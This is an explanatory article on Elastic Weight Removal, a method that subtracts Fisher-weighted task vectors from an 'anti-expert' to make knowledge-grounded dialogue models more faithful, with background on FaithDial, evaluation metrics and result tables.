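# Elastic Weight Removal for faithful dialogue generation

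## What is an unfaithful reply, and what was FaithDial built to fix?

Elastic Weight Removal (EWR) is a method for making dialogue models keep to the documents they are given. It trains a copy of the model on replies that stray from their documents, then subtracts the resulting weight changes from the original model, scaling each change by an estimate of that weight's importance. *Elastic Weight Removal for Faithful and Abstractive Dialogue Generation* (Daheim, Dziri and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method in March 2023. Nico Daheim of the Technical University of Darmstadt wrote it with Nouha Dziri of the Allen Institute for AI, Mrinmaya Sachan, Iryna Gurevych and Edoardo Ponti. A revised version appeared under the same title at NAACL, a large computational linguistics conference, in June 2024 (Daheim, Dziri and colleagues, 2024).

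Dziri, Ponti and others had already worked on the same problem by changing the data. In 2022 they released FaithDial, a set of conversations in which crowdworkers had rewritten the unfaithful replies. EWR relies on that earlier work for training examples and for one of its main measures.

### The task and its terms

In knowledge-grounded dialogue, a system receives the conversation so far and a text, called the knowledge, and writes the next turn. The knowledge might be a sentence from Wikipedia or an entry from a hotel's list of frequently asked questions. A working assistant would first have to find the right text, but Daheim and colleagues give the model the text that human annotators marked as relevant, so they can study only whether the model uses it properly. The model writes its reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, basing each one on the knowledge, the conversation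 and the tokens it has already written.

A reply is faithful when the knowledge supports all of it. *FAITHDIAL* (Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2022) defines this formally by treating the knowledge K as a set of facts. A reply is faithful to K if and only if one or more facts in K together entail it, meaning that the reply is true under every interpretation that makes those facts true. Daheim and colleagues use "hallucination" for the opposite of faithfulness, which is content that contradicts the knowledge or cannot be verified from it.

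This definition does not depend on whether a reply is true. In *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models*, Dziri, Milton and colleagues (2022) count a reply as hallucinated when the knowledge cannot fully verify it, "even if it is true in the real world". They also count opinions, feelings and personal experiences as hallucinated unless the text supports them. If the knowledge contains an error, a faithful reply repeats it. Daheim and colleagues acknowledge this as a limitation, since a system that retrieves the wrong text may give a wrong answer that is faithful to that text.

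They illustrate the terms with a constructed example. The knowledge states that the Flash, the comic-book hero, first appeared in "Showcase" #4 (October 1956), and the user asks which comic series he is from. Consider three possible replies:

| Reply | Faithful | Abstractive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| He first appeared in "Showcase" #4 (November 1956). | no | no |
| He first appeared in "Showcase" #4 (October 1956). | yes | no |
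| His first appearance was in Showcase #4 in October 1956. | yes | yes |

The first reply gets the month wrong, and that one word is enough to make it a hallucination. The second is correct but extractive, because it copies a span of the knowledge almost whole. The third is abstractive, because it rewords the same content. In the 2023 version of their paper, Daheim and colleagues describe abstractiveness more broadly, as rephrasing the knowledge and drawing new valid conclusions from it. The distinction matters because a model can be perfectly faithful by pasting the document into every reply, but few users would want to talk to it.

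### Why the training data teaches models to hallucinate

The main dataset in this work is Wizard of Wikipedia (WoW). To build it, Dinan, Roller and colleagues (2018) paired crowdworkers for conversations on 1,365 topics. One worker, the apprentice, played a curious learner. The other, the wizard, could read Wikipedia passages before each turn, picked the most relevant sentence if there was one, and wrote a reply based on it. The resulting 22,311 dialogues were meant for training a model to play the wizard.

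The instructions to the wizards explain much of the unsupported content in their replies. Wizards were described as eager to discuss the topic and told to present the knowledge in a fun and engaging way, not simply parrot it. People who want to be engaging tend to talk about themselves. In the sample dialogues that Dinan and colleagues print, one wizard professes a love of ice cream, another says armadillos are awesome, and a third mentions not being a strong swimmer, none of which comes from Wikipedia. Lack of a suitable sentence cannot be the main cause, since wizards chose the "no sentence used" option only 6.2% of the time.

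These workers did nothing wrong under their instructions, but their replies cause problems when used to train a model to be faithful. Dziri and colleagues audited the data in two rounds. In the first, two linguists labelled 200 training replies and found 19.7% fully hallucinated and 42.3% partly hallucinated, or 62.0% in all. In the second, four crowdworkers labelled 4,000 replies and found 74.4% fully or partly hallucinated. Dziri and colleagues' still larger audit for FaithDial found 71.4% of wizard replies hallucinated and 20.9% faithful. The rest were mostly generic remarks that convey no facts, such as "sounds good", or replies that fit the knowledge but ignored the other speaker.

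The 71.4% figure shows that when a model is trained to imitate wizards, most of its training examples contain a reply that goes beyond its document. It is not a rate of false statements. In the first audit, 50.9% of WoW's hallucinations were disclosure, the linguists' term for a speaker revealing opinions, feelings or experiences. Many of the others were outside facts, some of them true. The linguists also found that most hallucinated replies mixed supported and unsupported content.

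Standard training makes this worse than it sounds. The objective rewards the model for assigning high probability to whatever the human wrote, so a wizard's invented fondness for surfing is as good a target as a sentence about waves. Dziri, Milton and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, on WoW and had the same two linguists label 200 of its replies:

| Share of replies | Human wizards | GPT-2 trained on WoW |
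| --- | --- | --- |
| Fully hallucinated | 19.7% | 66.0% |
| Partly hallucinated | 42.3% | 15.2% |
| Hallucinated in all | 62.0% | 81.2% |
| Faithful and cooperative | 24.1% | 11.7% |

The overall rate rose by 19 points, but the change in the type of reply is more striking. Humans usually combined personal remarks with something from the snippet, while GPT-2 mostly made personal remarks without using the snippet. The comparison is imperfect because the human replies came from the training split and GPT-2's came from the test split. Still, a gap this large is hard to attribute to sampling error with samples of 200.

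It is less clear why the model produces unfaithful replies more often than its training data does. Dziri, Milton and colleagues suggest several causes without testing them. During training the model always continues from the human's words, but in use it continues from its own, so an early error can lead to later ones. Likelihood training also forces it to give some probability to every noisy example. Random sampling during generation may miss a correct reply that the model rates as most likely, and patterns learned in its original training on internet text may persist.

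One model in the same study did hallucinate less than the humans. CTRL, a version of GPT-2 that uses special control tokens to encourage objective, supported text, had a hallucination rate of 36.0% on WoW. But 42.0% of its replies were uncooperative, and inspection showed that most of those copied large chunks of the knowledge without regard for the conversation. They fail in the same way as the second reply about the Flash, so any method in this area has to be checked for copying as well as hallucination.

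### Building FaithDial

If models learn to hallucinate from their training data, one remedy is to correct that data. To build FaithDial, Dziri and colleagues edited WoW instead of collecting new conversations. They reasoned that correcting a reply is faster than writing one, and that hallucinated and faithful versions of the same turn make a useful training pair. They preferred WoW to CMU-DoG and TopicalChat because a much larger share of the replies in those datasets were fully hallucinated (61.4% and 46.8%, compared with 19.7% in WoW). WoW's knowledge snippets were also much shorter, at about 27 words.

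The FaithDial team dropped conversations without attached knowledge and kept only those started by the learner, now called the Seeker. Because their budget was limited, they used only 44% of the remaining training conversations, but they used all of those in the validation and test sets. Workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk had to pass a 20-question test and a pilot round, and ten ended up doing the job. A linguistics student checked samples of their work daily.

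For each wizard reply, a worker first labeled whether the knowledge snippet supported it and what kind of speech act it was, then edited it according to the label. Workers replaced unsupported content in hallucinated replies with supported content, added something from the snippet to generic replies, and rewrote uncooperative replies to fit the conversation. They could not copy from the snippet, and automatic checks enforced this rule. The wizard also changed from a person to a bot whose only knowledge is its snippet. When the snippet did not answer the Seeker's question, the bot had to say it didn't know and then continue with what the snippet did offer.

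For example, in one exchange, a Seeker who is afraid of sharks asks whether the Wizard surfs. The original Wizard says it absolutely loves surfing. The edited Wizard explains that it is a virtual bot and cannot surf, sympathises about the sharks, and describes how a surfer rides a wave towards the shore. The worker also rewrote the Seeker's next line, which had asked where the Wizard likes to surf, because it no longer made sense.

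FaithDial contains 5,649 dialogues with 50,761 utterances. Workers edited 84.7% of the wizard's replies but only 28.1% of the Seeker's, so the conversations kept much of their original course. Admissions of ignorance are common because, in a sample of 45 dialogues, 48% included at least one question or remark that the wizard could not answer from the knowledge. Three new workers judged 500 edited replies by majority vote and found 94.4% faithful and 5.6% still hallucinated. The ban on copying seems to have worked, since FaithDial's replies use about as many words from the knowledge as WoW's do but rarely reproduce long runs of them.

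### Measuring faithfulness and copying

Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues also used FaithDial's labels to train a classifier, the Critic, to detect whether a reply is faithful to a given piece of knowledge. They started from RoBERTa-large, a pretrained language model, and trained it on about 14,000 hallucinated replies from WoW as negative examples and about 20,000 faithful replies, some original and some edited, as positive examples. A system's Critic score is the percentage of its replies that the classifier labels as hallucinated, so lower is better.

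The Critic classified 86.5% of examples correctly on its own test set. A classifier trained on MNLI, a general dataset of sentence pairs labelled for entailment, scored 81.6% on the same test set without having seen any of the Critic's data, so the Critic's advantage there was modest. On BEGIN, a separate benchmark of machine-written replies that the Critic had not trained on, the Critic scored 71.6% and the MNLI classifier scored 61.1%.

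Even under the best conditions, the Critic errs on roughly one example in seven. Its scores can still rank systems, but a score of 5% does not mean that exactly one reply in twenty is hallucinated. The Critic is also not independent of EWR. On WoW, Daheim and colleagues train the copy whose behaviour they subtract on replies that FaithDial's annotators labelled as hallucinations, and the Critic was trained on the same pool of judgements. Some of any improvement in Critic scores could therefore reflect that shared source, which is a good reason to use other measures as well.

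Q2 picks out likely answers in the reply, often names, and generates a question for each. It then answers the questions from the knowledge and gives credit where the two answers match or a language model classifies one as entailing the other. BERTScore compares the numerical representations that a pretrained language model assigns to the reply and the knowledge, so it can recognise some paraphrases. F1 measures token overlap, balancing the fraction of the reply that comes from the knowledge against the fraction of the knowledge that appears in the reply. Higher scores are better on all three metrics.

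F1 can score a hallucinated reply above a faithful one because it measures word overlap. On the Flash sentence, a hand count that ignores punctuation gives 0.71 for the hallucinated reply with the wrong month and 0.63 for the faithful paraphrase. Other automatic metrics share this weakness. In the doctoral thesis *Towards Building Coherent and Faithful Conversational Models*, Dziri (2023) tested a broad set of them on BEGIN, including BERTScore and Q2, and found that they relied heavily on word overlap and failed to rank faithful paraphrases properly. They did even worse with long documents, so WoW's short snippets are the easy case.

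Density directly measures how much a reply copies from the knowledge. Daheim and colleagues compute it as the average squared length of the copied spans, and a lower value means a more abstractive reply. Squaring gives long spans much more weight, since a run of seven copied words counts as 49, while a single copied word counts as 1. Reading Density alongside F1 helps to distinguish a model that has become more faithful from one that only copies more.

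Finally, BLEU compares short word sequences in the model's reply with those in a human-written reply, without using the knowledge, and gives a higher score for a closer match. Researchers use it as a rough check that a model still converses normally. According to the audit, however, most of the human replies in WoW are hallucinated, so a small fall in BLEU on that dataset may partly mean that the model has stopped imitating them.

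## How does Elastic Weight Removal change a model's weights?

EWR edits a model after training, whereas FaithDial changed the replies that a model learns from. A trained model's behaviour depends on a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, and the smaller model in the EWR experiments has 250 million of them. EWR changes these numbers using arithmetic that comes mostly from an earlier technique called task arithmetic (TA).

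### Task arithmetic and CaPE

In *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) fine-tune a model on a task (train it further on examples of the task) and subtract the old weights from the new ones. This gives a list of changes, one per weight, which they call the task vector, τ. Adding τ to the old weights gives the fine-tuned model, while subtracting τ from them moves each weight in the opposite direction.

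To remove a behaviour, then, you first train a copy of the model to do it on purpose. Such a copy is an anti-expert. With θ0 for the original weights and θAE for the anti-expert's,

τ = θAE − θ0

θ′ = θ0 − λτ = (1 + λ)θ0 − λθAE

Here θ′ is the new model and λ is a single positive number that sets the size of the step. Ilharco and colleagues choose λ by trying values on held-out data. With λ = 1, each new weight is as far from the original weight as the anti-expert's is, but in the opposite direction.

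The best evidence that subtracting a task vector can reduce an unwanted behavior comes from an experiment on toxic language. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic internet comments, then subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model's weights. The share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, while perplexity on Wikipedia text (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. A random vector of the same size changed neither number, so the vector's direction matters. Training the model directly to make toxic comments less likely cut the share of toxic outputs to zero, but perplexity rose above ten billion, so the model no longer worked as a language model.

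Hallucination is arguably harder to remove than toxicity. You can usually recognise a toxic sentence on its own, but whether a reply is hallucinated depends on the document it should be based on, so the subtraction has to change how the model uses its input.

Choubey, Fabbri and colleagues (2023), in *CaPE*, tried a related idea on news summaries that contained unsupported claims. Deleting the bad examples was costly. When they trained a summariser on only the quarter of the data that passed a filter for unsupported names, its word overlap with the reference summaries fell by 9%, and it recovered 21% fewer of the names in them. So they kept a base model trained on everything, fine-tuned one copy of it on clean examples (the expert, θE) and another on noisy ones (the anti-expert), and combined all three:

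θ′ = θ0 + λ(θE − θAE)

This is task arithmetic with two task vectors, one added and one subtracted, both scaled by the same λ. The full expression is θ0 + λ(θE − θ0) − λ(θAE − θ0), where the two λθ0 terms cancel.

### The objection to a single λ

Both methods use one λ for every parameter. Daheim and colleagues object that this treats all parameters as equally responsible for hallucination, when perhaps only a few are. They point to earlier work linking hallucinations to anomalous attention between a model's encoder, which reads the input, and its decoder, which writes the output. If hallucinations arise mainly there, subtracting from every parameter does needless damage. They also worry that several task vectors applied together may interfere with one another.

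Even with a single λ, weights move by different amounts because τ has a separate entry for each one, and a weight that the anti-expert's training didn't change stays where it was. But τ doesn't record how much each change matters. A large change to one weight can have little effect on the replies, while a tiny change to another affects all of them.

An anti-expert trained on hallucinated dialogue also learns general dialogue skills, so subtracting its task vector could weaken those too. According to *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), adding task vectors works well only if different skills occupy roughly orthogonal directions, so that changing one doesn't affect the others. Hallucinated and faithful dialogue have much in common, so their directions probably aren't that separate.

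### Fisher information

EWR's answer is to give each parameter its own scaling factor, based on its Fisher information. To estimate this for one weight, feed the model an input x, let it sample an output y, and work out how steeply the log-probability of y rises or falls as the weight changes. Square that slope, then average over many inputs:

f = average of (∂ log p(y | x) / ∂θ)²

Squaring stops positive and negative slopes from cancelling. The result, f, measures how sensitive the model's output distribution is to a weight. Changing one weight by a small amount δ shifts that distribution by about ½fδ² in KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. A small change to a weight with f = 9 therefore shifts the output distribution nine times as much as the same change to a weight with f = 1.

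The full Fisher information is a matrix with an entry for every pair of weights. A model with 250 million weights would need about 6 × 10¹⁶ entries, far too many to store. EWR keeps only the diagonal, one number per weight, and so ignores cases where two weights matter jointly. Matena and Raffel (2021), in *Merging Models with Fisher-Weighted Averaging*, estimate that computing the diagonal takes roughly as much computation as training on the same number of examples.

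The word "elastic" comes from Elastic Weight Consolidation (EWC), a 2017 DeepMind method for teaching a network a new task without erasing an old one. EWC penalises changes to each weight in proportion to that weight's Fisher information on the old task (van de Ven, 2025, *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*). EWR applies Fisher information only after training has finished. Fisher information may not measure a weight's importance reliably even in EWC, where *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning* reports that it gives inaccurate estimates in certain scenarios.

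### The algorithm

In its simplest form, with an anti-expert and no expert, EWR has four steps.

1. Fine-tune a pretrained model on the whole dialogue dataset. This gives θ0, which already hallucinates, because its training replies do. Daheim and colleagues start from Flan-T5, a publicly available family of encoder–decoder models, and train for ten epochs (passes through the data).
2. Fine-tune a copy of θ0 on hallucinated replies to get θAE, and subtract to get τ. This stage lasts only five epochs, to keep the copy from drifting too far from θ0.
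3. Estimate the diagonal Fisher twice: f0 for the dialogue model on the dialogue data, and f for the task vector on the hallucinated data.
4. Combine the two sets of weights, parameter by parameter:

θ′ = (λ0·f0·θ0 − λ·f·τ) / (λ0·f0 + λ·f)

As in task arithmetic, λ0 and λ set the overall influence of each part. The formula has a denominator because Fisher values can be orders of magnitude smaller than the weights.

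In step 3, Daheim and colleagues estimate f by loading the task vector into the network as if it were a full set of weights and measuring the sensitivity of that network. But a network made only of small differences isn't a working dialogue model, and the 2023 version of the paper notes that task vectors may be unable to produce meaningful text. It is therefore hard to see why the sensitive weights in such a network should be the ones that cause hallucination. In the NAACL version, Daheim and colleagues agree that measuring f at θAE is better grounded in theory, and report that both choices performed similarly. This is reassuring about the results, but it gives less support to the explanation, because the exact choice of "important" weights may not matter very much.

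The two versions also differ on where y comes from. In 2023, Daheim and colleagues computed the Fisher on the dataset's annotated replies and called the estimate unbiased. Kunstner, Balles and Hennig had already explained in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (2019) why such an estimate is generally biased. The Fisher is defined using labels sampled from the model, and annotated labels give the same result only when the model closely matches the process that produced the data. The slopes can be steep for an annotated reply that the model would almost never write. The NAACL version cites their paper and describes sampling the labels from the model.

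How much this matters for EWR is unclear. When van de Ven compared the two estimates for Elastic Weight Consolidation on a sequence of image-classification tasks, accuracy was 83.8% with sampled labels and 83.3% with annotated ones, a difference too small to show which is better. The gap could be wider in EWR, because a network built from τ won't match the data at all. Both versions of the paper report identical EWR scores. Recomputing the Fisher would probably have changed at least some of them, so one of the two descriptions may not match the runs that produced the scores.

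### What the formula does to a single weight

The combination formula has a side effect that is easy to miss. Define

w = λf / (λ0f0 + λf)

This is a number between 0 and 1 that grows as the weight matters more to the anti-expert and less to the dialogue model. The other share, λ0f0 / (λ0f0 + λf), is then 1 − w, and the formula becomes

θ′ = (1 − w)θ0 − wτ

Substituting θAE − θ0 for τ gives

θ′ = (1 − w)θ0 − wθAE + wθ0 = θ0 − wθAE

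Daheim and colleagues give this last form and interpret it as a competition between f0 and f, where a large f0 preserves a weight and a large f changes it. This is correct, but it leaves out that the formula subtracts a fraction of the anti-expert's entire weight, not just of what the anti-expert learned. The form with (1 − w) in front shows the two effects separately. The term −wτ reverses the anti-expert's training, as in task arithmetic, and the factor (1 − w) shrinks the original weight towards zero.

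An invented example shows the sizes involved. Suppose that a weight is 0.50 in the dialogue model and 0.60 in the anti-expert, so τ = 0.10, and set λ0 = 1 and λ = 0.15. (Daheim and colleagues used λ = 0.15 for EWR and λ = 1 for task arithmetic. The Fisher values below are made up, and the results are rounded.)

| Method | f0 | f | w | Change from shrinkage | Change from −τ | New weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
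| EWR | 9 | 1 | 0.016 | −0.008 | −0.002 | 0.490 |
| EWR | 1 | 1 | 0.130 | −0.065 | −0.013 | 0.422 |
| EWR | 1 | 9 | 0.574 | −0.287 | −0.057 | 0.155 |
| TA, λ = 1 | any | any | n/a | 0 | −0.100 | 0.400 |

As intended, EWR barely changes the weight when the dialogue model depends on it and changes it a lot when the anti-expert does. Task arithmetic gives 0.40 whatever the Fisher values are. But in every EWR row, shrinkage accounts for five-sixths of the change, because the original weight is five times as large as τ. If the Fisher had scaled only the task vector, giving θ0 − wτ, the weight in the third row would have been 0.443 instead of 0.155.

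EWR multiplies a weight by (1 − w) even when the anti-expert hasn't changed it, whereas task arithmetic leaves that weight alone because the difference, τ, is zero. This happens because EWR adapts a formula that Matena and Raffel made for merging complete models. Their formula takes a Fisher-weighted average of the models' weights, so if two models share a value, the merged model keeps it. EWR puts τ where that formula expects a full weight.

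Daheim and colleagues expect EWR to suit parameter-efficient fine-tuning, where training changes only a small subset of the weights, because τ is zero for the rest. As written, however, the formula would shrink those unchanged weights too, unless f is also zero for them or the user leaves them out of the merge.

Shrinking a weight that matters a lot on hallucinated data and little on ordinary dialogue might be a reasonable way to reduce hallucination. But it is a different mechanism from subtracting what the anti-expert learned, and the published experiments don't separate the two. One could separate them by setting τ to zero, keeping the same w for each weight, and measuring how much of the improvement remains. Neither version of the paper reports this test or typical values of w. EWR's models still converse about as well as before, so w is presumably small for most of the weights that dialogue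 depends on.

### Adding an expert on rephrasing

Making a model more faithful can also make it copy more, so Daheim and colleagues extend EWR with an abstractiveness expert, a copy of the dialogue model fine-tuned on replies that reword their documents. Its task vector goes into the numerator with a plus sign:

λ0·f0·θ0 − λAE·fAE·τAE + λE·fE·τE

In the pseudocode of the 2023 version, the expert's Fisher term also adds to the denominator. The NAACL version recommends subtracting it, which Daheim and colleagues found more stable:

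λ0·f0 + λAE·fAE − λE·fE

They don't say why it is more stable, but the algebra suggests a reason. The anti-expert's term shrinks the original weight and the expert's term now does the opposite. If λAE·fAE and λE·fE are equal, the shrinkage cancels completely and the update reduces to

θ′ = θ0 + (λAE·fAE / λ0·f0)(θE − θAE)

which is CaPE with a separate λ for each weight. The drawback is that the denominator can now reach zero. Daheim and colleagues suggest adding a small constant to avoid this, although a denominator merely close to zero could still produce a very large weight.

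### What the experts and anti-experts learn from

Daheim and colleagues describe the subtraction as an approximate way of removing training examples. They expect it to reduce only the kinds of hallucination that the anti-expert was trained on, so the result depends on the choice of examples for the anti-expert as well as on the formula.

For WoW, the examples are the replies that FaithDial's annotators labelled as hallucinations. Other datasets have no such labels, including DSTC9, which contains customer-service conversations grounded in short FAQ entries, and DSTC11, which extends it with customer reviews. So for these, Daheim and colleagues keep each human reply and replace its document with a random one from the same dataset.

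Swapping the documents is easy and needs no annotators. Suppose a guest asks whether a hotel allows pets and the reply gives the correct policy, but the document now describes parking at a different hotel. The model can learn that reply only by producing facts that its document doesn't contain. Because the replies themselves are ordinary, the anti-expert mainly learns to ignore the document. Daheim and colleagues found that this worked about as well as the human labels, so EWR can be used on data that nobody has checked for hallucinations.

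Daheim and colleagues choose examples for the abstractiveness expert using Density and coverage, which measures how far a reply uses individual words from the document. Low Density alone isn't enough, because a reply such as "I love comics!" copies nothing from the knowledge about the Flash but doesn't use it either. In the 2023 version, they sort replies into three equal groups by Density and keep only the high-coverage replies from the lowest group. These replies use the document's words without copying long runs of them.

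The NAACL text gives the same reasoning but ends by "taking the high density examples". This is almost certainly a mistake, because those examples would train the expert to copy, which is the opposite of its purpose. A reimplementation would need examples with low density and high coverage. Selecting examples this way also leaves a smaller training set, which Daheim and colleagues acknowledge may hurt the expert.

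### The cost of running the edited model

Experts and anti-experts can also steer a model without changing its weights. DExperts, which Daheim and colleagues use as a baseline, runs the base model, an expert and an anti-expert side by side. For each token, it multiplies the base model's probability by the expert's and divides by the anti-expert's, which favours tokens that are more probable under the expert than under the anti-expert. Another baseline, noisy channel reranking, generates several candidate replies and rescores them, partly by how well each reply predicts the document. Daheim and colleagues note that both methods triple the number of parameters needed at inference, when the model is answering users.

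EWR produces a single model of the original size that runs at the original speed, but making it takes extra computation. An anti-expert trained on swapped documents uses as many examples as the main model but half as many epochs, and by Matena and Raffel's estimate, the two Fisher calculations add the equivalent of roughly two more epochs. Fine-tuning any one model took at most half a day on the hardware Daheim and colleagues used. Trying a different λ afterwards only requires repeating the arithmetic on the stored weights and Fishers, not retraining.

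## How far did hallucination fall, and what did it cost?

Daheim and colleagues tested EWR on Flan-T5 models with 250 million and 780 million parameters, and gave every model the correct document. All the models decoded with the same beam search, which keeps the ten most probable partial replies and extends them until they are complete.

### The datasets and the rival methods

WoW has 4,356 test replies on topics that also appear in its training data (the "seen" split) and 4,380 on topics that don't (the "unseen" split). DSTC9 has 1,981 test replies and follows a task that *Beyond Domain APIs* (2020) introduced, in which customers ask questions that a booking database can't answer, such as how large a pet they may take on a train.

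DSTC11 is harder. Zhao, Gella and colleagues built it in *What do others think?* (2023) around questions that only customer reviews can answer, such as whether a hotel's wifi is reliable. Each reply draws on about four review sentences on average. When reviewers disagree, the reply should convey both sides and roughly how common each opinion is. The DSTC11 test set was not yet available to Daheim and colleagues, so they report scores on the 2,129 validation examples. They didn't tune λ on those examples, but they normally choose each model's best epoch by its validation loss. If they did so here, the DSTC11 scores make every method look slightly better than it is.

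Two rival methods, CTRL and Quark, work by labelling replies. *Increasing Faithfulness in Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue with Controllable Features* (Rashkin, Reitter and colleagues, 2021) adapted CTRL to this task by labelling each WoW training reply in three ways: whether a classifier judged that the document entails it, how many of its words come from the document, and whether it uses the first person. The model learns which kinds of reply go with which labels, and when it answers a user, it always receives the labels for a well-supported reply. Daheim and colleagues use the first two labels.

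Quark (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022), designed to make models unlearn toxic or repetitive text, also labels the model's own output. Over several rounds, the model writes samples, a scoring function sorts them into grades, and the model trains on them with the grades attached. Daheim and colleagues give Quark the same labels as CTRL, so the main difference between the two is this extra training on generated replies.

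The other two competing methods run extra models alongside the main one at inference. *DExperts* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) uses an expert and an anti-expert. Noisy-channel reranking, introduced in *Controllable Factuality in Document-Grounded Dialog Systems Using a Noisy Channel Model* (Daheim, Thulke and colleagues, 2022), also scores how naturally each reply follows the conversation.

### Results on Wizard of Wikipedia

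These are the main scores for the 250M model. The WoW columns cover the seen topics.

| Model | WoW Critic ↓ | WoW Q2 ↑ | WoW Density ↓ | DSTC9 Critic ↓ | DSTC9 Q2 ↑ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flan-T5 | 24.3 | 76.2 | 12.4 | 6.2 | 62.3 |
| Flan-T5 + TA | 19.4 | 75.9 | 11.1 | 2.5 | 79.6 |
| Flan-T5 + EWR | 18.1 | 78.0 | 13.5 | 4.3 | 78.4 |
| CaPE | 13.2 | 78.2 | 11.2 | 2.3 | 72.5 |
| CaPE + EWR | 9.4 | 78.7 | 13.6 | 2.6 | 79.2 |
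| CTRL | 10.3 | 83.9 | 13.9 | 5.3 | 79.8 |
| CTRL + TA | 8.9 | 82.7 | 13.0 | 1.2 | 89.5 |
| CTRL + EWR | 5.7 | 86.8 | 16.3 | 2.3 | 85.3 |
| Quark | 7.9 | 91.9 | 18.6 | 5.7 | 73.1 |
| DExperts | 14.8 | 79.6 | 14.3 | 2.9 | 74.9 |
| Noisy channel | 24.0 | 78.6 | 13.1 | 5.1 | 67.1 |

EWR alone lowered the Critic score on WoW from 24.3 to 18.1, reducing flagged replies by about a quarter. Task arithmetic reached 19.4 without Fisher information, so most of the improvement comes from the subtraction and only 1.3 points from the Fisher weighting.

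The 1.3-point gap is small, with a standard error of about 0.8 points if you treat the two sets of replies as independent samples. That error excludes differences between training runs, which can be larger. Daheim, Möllenhoff and colleagues (2023) replicated the WoW set-up in *Model Merging by Uncertainty-Based Gradient Matching*, and their unedited 250M model scored 27.5 instead of 24.3.

EWR has a clearer lead over task arithmetic when the starting model is CTRL. Task arithmetic lowered CTRL's Critic score from 10.3 to 8.9, while EWR lowered it to 5.7, the lowest WoW score in the table. But CTRL's labels account for most of the improvement, 14.0 of the 18.6 points between plain Flan-T5 and CTRL with EWR.

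CaPE also did better than EWR alone, scoring 13.2, and it copied less. It uses a single λ, but it adds an expert trained on replies that a classifier judged to be entailed by the document. On WoW, adding good examples seems to have helped more than subtracting bad ones more finely. Applying EWR on top of CaPE lowered the score to 9.4.

CTRL with EWR has a better Critic score than Quark, but Quark leads on Q2 (91.9 to 86.8), BERTScore and F1. Those three metrics all favour word overlap, and Quark copies more than any other method in the table, so some of its lead may just come from copying.

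DExperts did worse than CaPE despite the extra models. CaPE uses the same expert and anti-expert but merges them into one model. Noisy-channel reranking barely changed the Critic score. It can only choose among the candidates it receives, and Daheim and colleagues note that it improves with a larger beam, but they kept the beam size at ten for all methods. The NAACL version of the EWR paper adds two more methods that had little effect on WoW. Dial-BeInfo, which puts irrelevant documents into the training inputs, scored 23.0, and loss truncation, which drops the training examples that the model predicts worst, scored 24.9.

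None of these methods severely reduced response quality, as measured by BLEU. On WoW, EWR lowered BLEU from 18.5 to 18.1 for the 250M model and from 18.6 to 17.3 for the 780M model.

### Does Fisher weighting beat task arithmetic?

The 250M results on DSTC9 go the other way. Task arithmetic lowered the Critic score from 6.2 to 2.5 and EWR only to 4.3. On top of CTRL, task arithmetic reached 1.2 and EWR 2.3. With the 780M model, the order reverses again:

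| Critic score ↓ | TA | EWR | CTRL + TA | CTRL + EWR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WoW, 250M | 19.4 | 18.1 | 8.9 | 5.7 |
| WoW, 780M | 16.7 | 16.9 | 7.2 | 7.0 |
| DSTC9, 250M | 2.5 | 4.3 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| DSTC9, 780M | 3.7 | 2.8 | 2.6 | 0.8 |

EWR has the lower score in five of these eight comparisons, and two of the eight are close to ties. Daheim and colleagues mention the smaller model on DSTC9 as an exception but don't explain it. It's hard to see a pattern you could use to choose a method in advance.

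CTRL and Quark improved the Critic score much less on DSTC9 than on WoW. Daheim and colleagues suspect that the labels are the cause. DSTC9's documents are FAQ entries, which contain a question as well as an answer, and the human replies usually end by asking whether the customer needs anything else. Both questions affect word overlap but have little to do with faithfulness.

EWR did well on the two harder tests. On WoW's unseen topics, it lowered the Critic score from 22.7 to 17.7, while task arithmetic lowered it to 19.2. EWR's reduction was nearly as large as on seen topics, which suggests that the subtraction removed general habits, such as offering personal opinions, and not just false statements about particular topics.

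On DSTC11, the Critic score fell from 76.6 to 60.0 with task arithmetic and to 41.1 with EWR. This is EWR's largest improvement and its largest lead over task arithmetic, even though λ was not tuned for this dataset. The Critic still flagged about two in five of EWR's replies. The other metrics improved less. Q2 rose from 49.7 to 57.3, and F1 rose by only 1.5 points with EWR, compared with 6.5 with task arithmetic. The Critic was trained on replies to single Wikipedia snippets, so its scores may be less reliable for summaries of several conflicting reviews.

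### What human raters found

Daheim and colleagues also had three graduate students in natural language processing, all from one of their institutions, rate replies to 218 examples from WoW and DSTC9. They don't report how many examples came from each dataset, but the DSTC9 percentages all fit 100 examples with three ratings each, which would leave 118 for WoW.

The raters first decided whether each reply was attributable, following *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021). Roughly, a reply is attributable if an ordinary listener would agree with the sentence "According to this document, [the reply's content]." For DSTC9, a reply also failed if it left out information important to the customer.

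They then rated cooperativeness as 1 for a reply that ignores the conversation, 2 for one that follows on logically, and 3 for one that acknowledges the user and asks a follow-up question. They rated paraphrasing as either 1 for a reply that mostly copies the document or 2 for one that rewords it. An average of 1.19 means that raters saw rewording in 19% of cases.

| Model (250M) | WoW attributable | DSTC9 attributable | WoW cooperativeness | DSTC9 cooperativeness | WoW paraphrasing | DSTC9 paraphrasing |
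| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flan-T5 | 72.3% | 89.7% | 1.74 | 2.83 | 1.19 | 1.71 |
| EWR + abstractiveness expert | 75.1% | 94.7% | 1.62 | 2.41 | 1.25 | 1.49 |
| CTRL | 85.5% | 94.7% | 1.58 | 2.72 | 1.12 | 1.42 |
| CTRL + TA | 88.8% | 97.0% | 1.58 | 2.63 | 1.16 | 1.40 |
| CTRL + EWR | 96.8% | 98.0% | 1.50 | 2.50 | 1.08 | 1.36 |
| Quark | 93.1% | 86.0% | 1.51 | 2.89 | 1.05 | 1.66 |

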